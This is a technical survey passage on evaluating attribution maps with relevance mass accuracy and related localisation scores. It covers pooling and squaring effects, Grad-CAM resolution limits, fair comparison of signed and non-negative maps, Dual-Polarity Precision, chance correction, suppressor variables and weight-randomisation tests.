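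In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) kept the measure but replaced the data. They object that a correct answer on CLEVR-XAI doesn't prove that the network followed the steps in the question's program. They trained two networks of the same design on grids of coloured shapes. One had to learn spatial relations such as "left of", while the other could succeed by counting every object of the right colour and shape. The second network answered every question correctly on grids where counting works, but only 49% on grids where it fails. A good explanation method should therefore give the two networks clearly different maps, but one method, MultiViz, had a relevance mass accuracy of about 0.44 for both.

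Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, apply the measure to ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. They add up the colour channels, count only positive relevance and exclude images in which the object covers 2% or less. With a ResNet-50 network, SmoothGrad scored 0.57, Integrated Gradients 0.52 and the plain gradient 0.49. Integrated Gradients had scored higher than SmoothGrad on the colour questions of CLEVR-XAI (0.70 to 0.55), so the order of the two methods did not hold for photographs and a different pooling rule.

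## Why does the score favour some methods?

Most methods on CLEVR-XAI got their best mass score with a pooling rule that squares the relevances. Squaring adds no information about the network, because taking the square root of every pixel recovers the original map. Yet it raised the mean score of LRP with α1β0 in all layers from 0.55 to 0.80. The score therefore depends partly on how evenly the map's values are spread, not only on where the relevance falls.

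### What squaring does to the ratio

The effect is easiest to see in terms of odds. Let $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ be the sums of relevance inside and outside the mask, and $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ the sums of squared relevance. The odds are $S_{\text{in}}/S_{\text{out}}$, and RMA is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Squaring changes the odds to

$$\frac{Q_{\text{in}}}{Q_{\text{out}}} = \frac{S_{\text{in}}}{S_{\text{out}}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{in}}}{m_{\text{out}}}, \qquad m_{\text{in}} = \frac{Q_{\text{in}}}{S_{\text{in}}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p^2}{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}$$

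with $m_{\text{out}}$ defined in the same way for the pixels outside. The quantity m is a region's mass-weighted mean relevance, an average in which each pixel counts in proportion to its own relevance. Squaring raises the score if this mean is higher inside the mask than outside, and lowers it if the mean is higher outside.

A mass-weighted mean exceeds the ordinary mean by the variance divided by the ordinary mean, so it is large when a few pixels hold most of a region's relevance. If 100 pixels have a total relevance of 100, the ordinary mean is always 1, but the mass-weighted mean m is 1 when the relevance is spread evenly and 100 when one pixel has all of it.

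Suppose the mask contains one pixel with a relevance of 4, and eight pixels outside it have a relevance of 1 each. RMA is 4/12, or 0.33. The mass-weighted means are 4 inside and 1 outside, so squaring multiplies the odds by four, from 1:2 to 2:1, and RMA rises to 16/24, or 0.67. Now suppose a second map has four pixels of 2 each inside the mask and a single pixel of 4 outside. RMA is 8/12, or 0.67. The means are 2 inside and 4 outside, so squaring halves the odds, from 2:1 to 1:1, and RMA drops to 16/32, or 0.50, which ranks the second map below the first instead of above it.

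The 2020 version of the benchmark gives a rough idea of how squaring affects real maps, because l2-norm-sq is the square of the l2-norm at every pixel. Judging by the mean scores under these two rules, squaring multiplied the odds by about 3.3 for both LRP and Integrated Gradients, and by about 2.3 for Gradient×Input. So for all three methods, relevance was more intense on the target than elsewhere. Squaring doesn't explain LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients, since both gained by about the same factor.

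### From squares to the pointing game

Higher powers push the score further in the same direction for both example maps:

| Power | One pixel of 4 inside, eight of 1 outside | Four pixels of 2 inside, one of 4 outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Raising every pixel in a map to the power 0 turns all non-zero pixels into 1, so a map without zeros scores the fraction of the image that the mask covers. As the power grows, the highest pixel outweighs all the others combined, and RMA approaches 1 if that pixel is in the mask and 0 if it isn't. In the limit, this is the pointing game without the margin that Zhang and colleagues allowed. Squaring a map therefore moves RMA slightly towards testing only the highest pixel.

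The score doesn't always move in one direction as the power increases. Suppose 100 pixels in the mask have a relevance of 10, and outside it 1,000 pixels have 1 and one pixel has 20. RMA is 0.50. Squaring the relevances raises it to 0.88 by reducing the weak background's share, but at power 8 it falls to 0.28 because the stray pixel now holds most of the relevance. This map would be a miss in the pointing game.

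If several pixels tie for the highest value, RMA approaches the share of them that lies in the mask. Quantus uses a more lenient rule, which counts a hit if any tied pixel is in the mask. *Playing the Network Backward* measures how much this rule helps KernelSHAP, which gives every pixel in a patch the same value. On photographs, a median of 1,031 pixels tied for the maximum. KernelSHAP's hit rate was 0.961 under the Quantus rule but 0.833 when one of the tied pixels was drawn at random.

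Raising the relevance values to any positive power keeps the pixels in the same order, so relevance rank accuracy doesn't change. It is 1 for the map with one pixel in the mask, and 3/4 for the map with four. A change in contrast can therefore raise RMA without changing the ranking.

The CLEVR-XAI results need to be read with care because the methods' values were raised to different powers. Arras and colleagues squared the relevances of LRP and Integrated Gradients, but raised the derivatives of the gradient and SmoothGrad to the fourth power. VarGrad also reaches the fourth power, because it is a variance, which already averages squared deviations, and was then squared. Grad-CAM has no channels to pool, so its values were not squared. Squaring them would probably not have helped its score, because its highest pixels often missed the target and would have gained more weight.

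### A few extreme pixels

If one background pixel holds a share s of the total relevance, RMA can be at most 1 − s, however well the rest of the map fits the object. Suppose each of the cat's 1,000 pixels has a relevance of 1 and one background pixel has a relevance of 100. RMA is then 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. If the relevance values are squared first, RMA drops to 1,000/11,000, or 0.09.

An extreme pixel on the object has the opposite effect. Suppose all 10,000 pixels of the image have a relevance of 1, except for one cat pixel with 1,000. This map contains almost no information about where the cat is, but its RMA is 0.18. Squaring the relevance values raises the RMA to 0.99. RRA stays at about 0.10, the chance level, if the program breaks ties at random.

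Concentrating the relevance raises the average score over many images only if the peaks fall on the object more often than the rest of the relevance does. A map with all its relevance on one randomly chosen pixel scores 0 or 1 on each image, but its average is the mask's share of the image. Concentration can also make the scores vary more if the peaks hit the object in some images and miss it in others. On the simple questions, the gradient's mass scores had a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for its rank scores. For Integrated Gradients the figures were 0.27 and 0.18, and for LRP 0.17 and 0.15.

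Capping reduces the influence of extreme pixels, whereas squaring increases it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* caps values at the 99.9th percentile, which lowers only about 262 pixels in each 512 by 512 image. Neither capping nor squaring uses information from the network, so neither can separate noise from real evidence.

### Object size and coarse maps

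Large objects are easier to hit by chance, and a small error in position puts a smaller share of the relevance outside them. Suppose a map spreads its relevance evenly over a round object and a two-pixel rim around it. RMA is 0.63 if the object covers 189 pixels, the average size of small targets on CLEVR-XAI, and 0.77 if it covers 679 pixels, the average size of large targets.

Methods differ in how much they gain from a large target. When Arras and colleagues kept only targets of at least 1,000 pixels, LRP's mass score rose from 0.85 to 0.91, but the gradient's rose from 0.49 to 0.82, slightly above the 0.80 of Integrated Gradients. A benchmark with only large objects would have made the gradient look like a good method. Part of the gain may be genuine, because large targets are less often hidden behind other objects and the network may find them more reliably. But the network's confidence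 seems to matter much less, since the gradient scored only 0.51 on answers with a probability above 0.99999.

Object size matters most for Grad-CAM, because of its coarse grid. Each of the CLEVR-XAI network's four convolutional layers moves a 3-by-3 filter in steps of two pixels without padding the edges, so the image shrinks from 128 pixels across to 63, 31, 15 and finally 7. Each of the 49 cells in the final 7-by-7 grid therefore covers about 334 pixels (16,384/49), nearly twice the area of an average small object.

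Even a map that puts all its relevance in the right cell can't score well on an object of 189 pixels. If that relevance were spread evenly over the cell's 334 pixels, an object in the middle would contain 0.57 of it. But Arras and colleagues enlarged the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends each cell into its neighbours and spreads its relevance over about four times the area. A round object of 189 pixels then contains at most about 0.38 of the relevance if it is centred on a cell, and about 0.14 if it is centred where four cells meet. Using more cells can't raise these limits, because the RMA of a sum of maps is a weighted average of their separate scores. For a round object of 679 pixels centred on a cell, the limit is about 0.85.

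Stretching the grid over the whole image also moves relevance outwards. Without padding, the outermost cells respond to areas centred about 16 pixels from the edge of the image, but stretching puts their centres only about 9 pixels from the edge. This shift of about 7 pixels is almost the radius of a small object.

Grad-CAM's actual mass score of 0.09 is below all these limits, so resolution can't fully explain it. Arras and colleagues point to another cause. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in a grid, which dilutes the information about where a feature mattered. If the same feature responds to two objects and the question concerns only one, a single weight for the whole grid can't separate them.

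Grad-CAM does far better on photographs. *Playing the Network Backward* reports 0.664 for Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 network, against 0.510 for Integrated Gradients and 0.481 for the gradient, on a measure almost identical to RMA. That network's last grid is also 7 by 7, but the main object in an ImageNet photograph often fills much of the picture. A low RMA for a coarse map is a fair result if the user wants to know which pixels mattered, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the map picked the right object.

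### Sharper routing inside the network

Squaring a finished map can't change its ranking, but a method can also apply a power to the contributions at every neuron on the way back, which can. *Playing the Network Backward* tests this with a method it calls the Routing Game. Two players move backward from the output to the pixels, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly a player prefers the largest contribution. Among contributions of the same sign, the probability of choosing input i is

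$$\pi_i \propto |z_i|^{1/\tau}$$

At τ = 1, this gives the same shares as the αβ-rule, and at τ = 0.5, it squares each contribution before dividing the relevance. With positive contributions of 3 and 1, the larger one gets 0.75 of the positive share at τ = 1, 0.90 at τ = 0.5 and 0.97 at τ = 0.3.

The study uses α = 2 and β = 1, so its maps contain positive and negative values. It takes absolute values before computing attribution localisation, the share of absolute relevance inside a pixel mask, so evidence against the class also counts as relevance. The main test uses photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. For each method, the researchers used 50 images to choose the settings with the best combined rank on three localisation measures, then tested those settings on 565 other images.

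| Method | Attribution localisation | Highest pixel in mask | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Sensitivity to noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing Game, τ = 0.4 | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.833 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| Routing Game, τ = 1 | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
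| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 |

AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. The pixel-flipping column gives the average class score over the first 20% of replaced pixels, so a low value means those pixels mattered to the network's output. The last column gives the largest change in the map, relative to its original size, across 50 trials of adding random noise to each image.

The Routing Game beat the best earlier methods on localisation by 0.711 to 0.644, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. On pixel flipping it was clearly worse than both LRP methods. It was also far less stable than its τ = 1 version. Noise changed the map by up to 73% of its size on average, compared with 17% at τ = 1.

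These two versions differ in other settings as well, such as one that reduces the influence of patches whose attention weights are unstable. The researchers therefore also varied τ alone:

| τ | Attribution localisation | Highest pixel in mask | Top 1,000 pixels in mask | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.723 | 0.816 | 0.746 | 7.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.788 | 7.48 |
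| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.830 | 0.812 | 7.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.827 | 0.801 | 7.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 0.777 | 0.763 | 6.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.506 | 0.743 | 0.715 | 7.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.477 | 0.683 | 0.673 | 7.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.461 | 0.628 | 0.629 | 7.42 |

Localisation rises steadily from 0.461 to 0.723 as the routing becomes sharper, but the other columns suggest that the reason for the rise changes. From τ = 1 to τ = 0.5, many more of the top 1,000 pixels also fall on the object, so the map highlights a different area. From τ = 0.5 to τ = 0.3, the share of top pixels on the object drops from 0.812 to 0.746, so the further gain in localisation comes from concentrating more relevance on fewer pixels.

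Pixel-flipping results are best at τ = 0.7, where localisation is only 0.556. Lowering τ to 0.7 sharpens the routing and improves both measures, which is some evidence of a better explanation. Below 0.7, localisation keeps improving, but the pixels that the map ranks highest matter less to the network. The researchers warn that sharper routing can remove evidence outside the mask that the network did use.

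Another comparison in the study separates the two measures even more clearly. By default, the Routing Game treats the transformer's attention weights as fixed. When the researchers let ordinary gradients flow through the attention layers instead, localisation fell from 0.711 to 0.624, but pixel flipping barely changed, from 7.48 to 7.50. The winning maps also depended less on what the network had learned than one would hope. After the researchers randomised most of the network's weights, the maps at τ = 0.4 still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals. The version at τ = 1 had about the same correlation, and no other method exceeded 0.28.

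The Routing Game also led in localisation on the Pascal VOC 2012 photographs, by 0.459 to 0.413, even though it kept its old settings while its competitors were retuned. Temperature did not have the same steady effect on the two convolutional networks. On VGG-16, localisation was 0.685 at τ = 0.3, 0.626 at τ = 0.5 and 0.643 at τ = 0.7. On ResNet-50, it stayed between 0.709 and 0.733 at every temperature.

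The order of the methods on ViT-B/16 depends on the power applied to the maps. As the power grows, each method's average localisation score approaches the share of its maps whose highest pixel lies in the mask. The γ-rule would rise from 0.644 towards 0.873 and overtake the Routing Game, which would rise from 0.711 towards 0.825. The gradient would fall from 0.411 towards 0.361. The search for settings was also uneven. On this network it covered 672 combinations for the Routing Game, 15 for the γ-rule, 11 for AttnLRP and one for the gradient.

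## How can signed and non-negative maps be compared fairly?

A comparison can favour signed or non-negative maps in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The evaluator may search more thoroughly for good settings for one method than for another. Converting maps to non-negative values can change the meaning of one method's map but not another's. The evaluator may also average scores over different images for different methods.

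### Three sources of unfairness

With absolute values, an α1β0 score measures only where the evidence for the class is, while an Integrated Gradients score also covers the evidence against it. If both methods put all their positive relevance on the cat, Integrated Gradients scores lower because it also shows, correctly, that the dog's muzzle counted against "tiger cat".

It is easier to spot when one method has been tried with more settings than another. On CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues tried SmoothGrad with four ways of computing the derivatives, five noise levels and four sample sizes, which gives up to 80 versions, or 800 with the ten pooling rules. Grad-CAM had three versions, one for each part of the last convolutional block, and needed no pooling. SmoothGrad reached a mass accuracy of 0.60, but with the noise level and sample size its inventors recommend, it would have scored at least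 0.10 lower, about the same as the plain gradient (0.49).

Trying many settings can also raise the best score by luck if there are few images. With the gradient's standard deviation of 0.35, an average over 50 images would have a standard error of about 0.05. If ten settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of the ten would score about 0.08 above the true average. In practice the gain is smaller because all the settings are tested on the same images, so their errors are partly correlated. CLEVR-XAI has enough questions to keep this gain below 0.003.

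Discarding images can raise a method's average, and this is hard to notice in a table of results. Suppose two methods both average 0.8 on 80 images with large objects. On 20 images with small objects, one method averages 0.2 and the other produces only empty maps. If the evaluator drops the empty maps, the method that produced them scores 0.80 and the other scores 0.68. Signed maps can benefit in the same way when the evaluator drops imprecise Integrated Gradients maps. The method's inventors suggest a limit of 5% error, and Arras and colleagues set a stricter one. If the imprecise maps come from images on which the network's output changes most abruptly, dropping them for only one method would distort its average.

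A nearly empty map can distort an average score more than an empty one. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) uses test images in which only the left half affects the angle that a network predicts. One of its Grad-CAM controls responds only to the right half, so it should have had almost no relevance on the left, but its average score for the left half was 0.092. On 46 of the 500 images, Grad-CAM's last step had set the whole right half to zero and only rounding errors remained on the left, so each of these maps scored 1. These 46 maps account for practically the whole average, since 46/500 is 0.092. An evaluator should therefore treat a map as empty when its total is below a small threshold, not just when it is exactly zero.

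### Choosing a conversion

Using one rule for every method prevents the evaluator from giving a preferred method a rule that raises its score, and it makes the comparison easy to repeat. But the same rule may not suit every method. For example, summing suits methods that estimate contributions, while taking a norm suits those that compute derivatives. A common rule is therefore fairest among methods that estimate the same kind of quantity, such as LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input.

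Choosing the best rule for each method addresses the complaint that an unsuitable rule lowered a method's score. The resulting scores show what each method can achieve, which helps their developers. They are a weaker guide to what a user will get, because a user explaining a new decision has no mask with which to choose the rule, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing the best rule also gives signed maps more chances at a high score, since several of the ten rules give the same result for non-negative maps.

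Keeping only positive values makes sense when the mask marks evidence for the class. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution maps for video, scores the share of positive relevance inside boxes around the objects. This rule suits gradient maps poorly. It also ignores negative relevance wherever it lies, so a map with +1 on the cat and −100 on an irrelevant background gets a perfect score.

Bin Zaqy and Bent make a good case for absolute values. Their networks predict directions, such as where a person is looking. When the prediction is an angle, pixels with positive relevance turn it one way and pixels with negative relevance turn it the other, so neither sign is evidence against anything. They count relevance of either sign in the correct half of the image because their test concerns only location. This is safe for their images because pixels in the other half provably cannot change the predicted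 angle, so any relevance there is an error.

The same argument applies to a classifier only if the mask contains every pixel that can raise or lower the score. The mask of all objects in a CLEVR scene nearly meets this condition, but the cat's mask in the photograph fails it because it leaves out the dog, which can also affect the score.

Bin Zaqy and Bent also tested whether the signs were right, using four networks that estimate the time of day from photographs of plants. They deleted each of the 100 pixels with the highest positive relevance, one at a time, and counted how often the prediction moved in the direction the sign implied. Guessing would give 50%. A version of Integrated Gradients for angles reached 60%, 53%, 52% and 74%, and they don't consider the two lowest results reliably better than chance. Taking absolute values loses little when the signs are this unreliable. This kind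 of test needs no mask, so an evaluator can use it to choose a conversion without looking at the localisation scores.

### Scoring each sign separately

The remaining option is to keep both signs and score them separately. Cedro and Chlebus, in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, do this with Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP). It rewards positive relevance inside the mask and negative relevance outside it:

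$$P_{\text{pos}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p^+}{\sum_p R_p^+}, \qquad P_{\text{neg}} = \frac{\sum_{p \notin M} R_p^-}{\sum_p R_p^-}, \qquad \mathrm{DPP} = \frac{P_{\text{pos}} + P_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

Here $R_p^+$ is $\max(R_p, 0)$ and $R_p^-$ is $\max(-R_p, 0)$, so $P_{\text{pos}}$ is RMA with negative values set to zero. A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero, so a map without negative values has a $P_{\text{neg}}$ of 0.

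Three possible "tiger cat" maps show how much the conversion matters:

| Relevance | RMA, positive values only | RMA, absolute values | DPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 on the cat, −4 on the dog | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| +8 on the cat, +2 on the dog | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| +10 and −4, both on the cat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The non-negative map in the second row scores higher than the map in the first row under absolute values, but lower under the other two measures. Its DPP is half its RMA because it has no negative relevance outside the mask.

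Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the shares of the positive and negative relevance that lie inside the mask. Since $P_{\text{neg}}$ is $1 - q^-$ for a signed map,

$$\mathrm{DPP} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q^+ - q^-}{2}$$

In a random signed map, the positive and negative shares both equal the mask share on average, so DPP is 0.5 whatever the size of the mask. But any other map with equal shares also scores 0.5. If 95% of the positive relevance and 95% of the negative relevance lie on the cat, RMA is 0.95 with either positive or absolute values, yet DPP is still 0.5. This is because DPP measures how well the signs separate the object from the background, not how much of the relevance lies on the object.

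For a uniform non-negative map, $P_{\text{pos}}$ is the mask share and $P_{\text{neg}}$ is 0, so DPP is half the mask share. No non-negative map can score above 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus give the baseline for such maps as 0, which is nearly right for tiny masks but too low for large ones.

### The scaling study

Cedro and Chlebus used DPP and RRA to test whether larger networks have better explanations. They compared 11 classifiers with between 7 and 303 million parameters. They trained four ResNets and three DenseNets, another family of convolutional networks, from scratch. The other four were a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet collections, and a DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays.

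The three image collections were photographs of pets, chest X-rays with areas of COVID-19 infection, and chest X-rays with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The masks cover on average 29.7%, 18.1% and 1.4% of the image, respectively. Cedro and Chlebus trained each model three times on each collection and explained 200 test images per run.

They used Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, the gradient (which they call Saliency) and two other methods. GradientSHAP averages products of gradients and differences from a baseline, using randomly chosen baselines and added noise. Feature Permutation swaps square patches between images and records how much the model's performance changes. These are the scores for the ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet, with chance levels that follow from the mask shares:

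| Map | Pets, RRA | Pets, DPP | COVID-19, RRA | COVID-19, DPP | Pneumothorax, RRA | Pneumothorax, DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Permutation | 0.372 | 0.508 | 0.292 | 0.541 | 0.019 | 0.499 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.458 | 0.225 | 0.266 | 0.120 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.356 | 0.500 | 0.198 | 0.499 | 0.016 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.358 | 0.500 | 0.201 | 0.499 | 0.018 | 0.500 |
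| Gradient | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.247 | 0.500 | 0.019 | 0.500 |
| Random signed map | 0.297 | 0.500 | 0.181 | 0.500 | 0.014 | 0.500 |
| Uniform non-negative map | 0.297 | 0.149 | 0.181 | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

On the pets, Grad-CAM's DPP of 0.225 implies that about 0.45 of its relevance lay on the animal, since $P_{\text{neg}}$ is 0. This is about one and a half times the chance level of 0.297. The figure for the non-empty maps may be higher, because an empty map scores 0. Integrated Gradients scored 0.500, exactly what random signed noise would get. Comparing the two DPP scores directly would therefore favour Integrated Gradients, although Grad-CAM has the higher RRA, 0.458 to 0.358. Cedro and Chlebus caution that Grad-CAM's smooth, coarse maps may have an advantage with large masks, so RRA doesn't settle which method is better either.

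The images were greyscale, so relevance could not cancel between colour channels within a pixel, and the scores isolate the effect of sign. For Integrated Gradients, a DPP of 0.500 means that positive and negative relevance had the same average share inside the mask. Keeping only positive values would therefore probably have given nearly the same mean RMA as taking absolute values. By contrast, Feature Permutation reached a DPP of 0.614 with DenseNet-169 on the COVID-19 images, the highest in the study. The share of its positive relevance inside the mask was 23 percentage points higher than that of its negative relevance, so taking absolute values would have given a lower RMA than keeping only positive values.

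Larger models did not have consistently better explanations. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 tests of model size, and 48 found no significant difference. The largest model in a family came first in 11 tests, and smaller models matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were negligible or small. Of 60 tests of pretraining on other images, 30 found no significant difference and the other 30 split evenly. Some of these tests are weak evidence, because the DenseNet-121 pretrained on X-rays failed to converge on two of the three datasets.

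DPP is weak evidence for the finding about model size. For the gradient, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients, every model's average DPP was between 0.495 and 0.504, so 27 of the 90 tests compared almost identical scores. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that DPP hardly distinguishes these maps. RRA is better evidence, and it also changed little with model size. On the pet images, Integrated Gradients had an RRA of 0.347 with ResNet-18 and 0.348 with ResNet-101.

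Pretraining on ImageNet made the maps depend more strongly on the learned weights, but neither mask-based measure showed a comparable gain. To measure this dependence, Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers and subtracted the absolute correlation between the old and new maps from 1, so a higher score means a larger change. For Integrated Gradients on the pet images, the score was 0.713 for the ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.994 for the pretrained one.

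### Correcting for chance

A chance-corrected score makes results with different mask sizes easier to compare. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, adapted the skill score from weather forecasting, which measures how far a forecast improves on a reference forecast. They used a random map as the reference. Applied to RMA, with m as the mask share, the formula is

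$$S = \frac{\mathrm{RMA} - m}{1 - m}$$

Correcting for chance sets a chance-level score to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. Grad-CAM's score falls from 0.45 to about 0.22 on the pets, from 0.24 to 0.07 on the COVID-19 images, and from 0.018 to 0.004 on the pneumothorax images. The correction changes scores most when masks are large. On CLEVR-XAI's single targets, it lowers LRP's score only from 0.85 to 0.846.

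It is safer to average RMA and the mask share over all images and then apply the formula once than to average the skill scores of individual images. If a mask covers 90% of one image and RMA is 0.5, the skill score for that image is −4, enough to cancel four perfect scores.

Bommer and colleagues also found that the same non-negative rule can do well on one network and badly on another. Their networks predicted the decade of a temperature map, and the region of interest was part of the North Atlantic. LRP with α1β0 had the highest localisation skill on a fully connected network, which they attribute to its use of positive relevance only, but the second-lowest on a convolutional network. They used rank-based measures, so the result doesn't transfer directly to RMA.

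Some measures can score signed maps without conversion. *xaitimesynth* includes one borrowed from eye-tracking research, which subtracts the map's mean from every value, divides by the standard deviation and averages the results inside the mask. Random maps score 0 on average for any mask size. For the four pixels with +6 and −2 inside the mask and +3 and −4 outside it, the score is about 0.32. The score is in standard deviations, though, so it doesn't give the share of relevance inside the mask.

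### A reporting procedure

The following steps deal with all three sources of unfairness:

1. State what positive and negative values mean for each method, then give the exact conversion and say whether it comes before or after channel pooling. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the conversion of signed maps in its definition of the score.
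2. Choose a main rule before looking at the scores, and show the results under several others. These should include positive values only and absolute values. If negative relevance has a clear meaning, report $P_{\text{pos}}$ and $P_{\text{neg}}$ separately and leave $P_{\text{neg}}$ blank for non-negative maps. If the ranking changes with the rule, report that there is no single ranking.
3. Tune on separate images, as *Playing the Network Backward* did, and give every method a similar number of settings to try. Where that is impossible, publish the number of settings for each method along with its score under the default ones.
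4. Compare methods on the images for which all of them produced a valid map, list the failures, and add a second average that counts failures as zero.
5. Give the chance level next to every score. For a test that asks whether relevance falls within the right part of a video, *READ* uses the fraction of frames in that part, which is the expected score of a uniform positive map. For images, the corresponding figure is the average mask share over exactly the images that the evaluator scored.

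## Does a high score mean the explanation is right?

A high relevance mass accuracy means that a map agrees with a mask. It doesn't measure faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the network used. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow and so scores low against the animal's mask. A map that outlines the animal scores 1, even if it was made without using the network.

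Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. In the study by Cedro and Chlebus, most maps for X-rays with a pneumothorax scored barely above chance. Either the attribution methods failed or the networks relied on something outside the marked area.

### How far synthetic scenes close the gap

Arras and colleagues argue that controlled scenes remove most of this problem, because the plain floor carries no information about the answer and which object is relevant depends on the question. A program that outlined every object without running the network would score 1 against the mask of all objects, but only about 0.16 against the target's mask, based on average mask sizes. Attribution methods get the question only through the network, so a high score against the target's mask must come from the network's processing.

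The defence also requires that the network used only the target. Shadows seem to matter little, judging by the colour questions, but other objects are harder to rule out. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", the network may have to distinguish it from a larger cyan sphere, and may compare its size with a neighbour's. A faithful map would then give those objects some relevance, which the score counts as an error. Arras and colleagues conclude from the colour questions that the network mainly focuses on the target whatever the question. But their evidence is the maps themselves, whose accuracy the benchmark is meant to measure. An independent test would be to render the scene again without the neighbour and see whether the network's score for the answer changes.

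A subtler problem is that the floor can help the network find the answer, even though it can't predict the answer on its own. The lighting in CLEVR scenes varies, and the floor shows how the light falls.

### Pixels that help without predicting the answer

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) use lighting as their example of a suppressor variable, an input that has no statistical association with the answer on its own but lets a model remove noise from other inputs.

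Suppose the value of an object pixel is the brightness of the paint plus the strength of the light, and a floor pixel records only the light. A network can recover the paint's brightness exactly by subtracting the floor pixel from the object pixel. If the paint is 3 and the light is 2, the pixels are 5 and 2 and the output is 3. As long as the light varies independently of the paint, the floor pixel alone reveals nothing about the paint. These are the scores against a mask that contains only the object pixel:

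| Map | Object pixel | Floor pixel | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute values | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gradient×Input, absolute values | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Gradient×Input, positive values only | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| LRP with α1β0 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

The maps with perfect scores, including the α1β0 map, get them because they leave out the floor. But the network did use the floor pixel. Setting it to 0 would raise the output from 3 to 5.

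Clark and colleagues wouldn't count the omission as a fault, because they consider a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the answer or the design of the data links it to the answer. By that standard, any relevance on the floor is a false positive. The definition is reasonable for studying the data but wrong for finding out what the network used.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) formalised importance as statistical dependence, and found that many popular methods do poorly by this standard even on linear problems. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the importance that different methods assign. Several methods can't give a suppressor zero importance when it correlates with another feature, although a few, such as PATTERN and FIRM, give it exactly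 zero. The size of a weight also may not match the feature's importance. If the floor pixel recorded only half the light, the network would have to subtract twice its value, so its derivative would be twice as large as the object pixel's even though the floor would not be twice as important.

The distinction also matters outside image benchmarks. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that high relevance on a protected attribute doesn't prove that a model predicts from that attribute. The model may only be using the attribute to remove related variation from other inputs.

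To test methods on harder problems, Clark and colleagues generated grey images of 64 by 64 pixels with T-shaped and L-shaped figures on a noisy background. The noise was either independent from pixel to pixel, smoothed so that nearby pixels were correlated, or a piece of an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel beside the figure carries information about the noise underneath the figure. They tested sixteen methods on three types of network. One of their measures, Importance Mass Accuracy, is the same ratio as RMA.

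They also scored four maps that don't depend on any network: two edge detectors, random noise, and the image itself with negative values set to zero. The attribution methods often failed to score significantly higher than the random and edge-detection baselines. Some of the apparent errors may have been correct attributions to suppressors. But suppressors wouldn't explain a low score on independent noise, because the background there contains nothing useful for the network to subtract.

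Even here, the mask depends on knowing how the images were generated. In the simplest task, a T appears near the top left for one class and an L near the bottom right for the other. A missing T is as informative as a visible L, so the mask includes both places, although one of them is empty in each image. In another task, both figures are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Neither figure alone is associated with the class, just like a suppressor. Clark and colleagues include both in the mask because they know the rule, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

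### Maps that survive random weights

If a map stays the same when the network's learned weights are randomised, it can't explain what the network learned, however well it fits the mask. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed the tests that Adebayo and colleagues based on this reasoning. The results were similar when they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

They also showed how a map can trace objects without any learning. In a network with a single convolutional layer, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the set of active units changes, so the edge stands out even if the weights are random. On CLEVR's plain floor, almost every edge belongs to an object or its shadow, so this effect could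 contribute to a good score against the mask of all objects.

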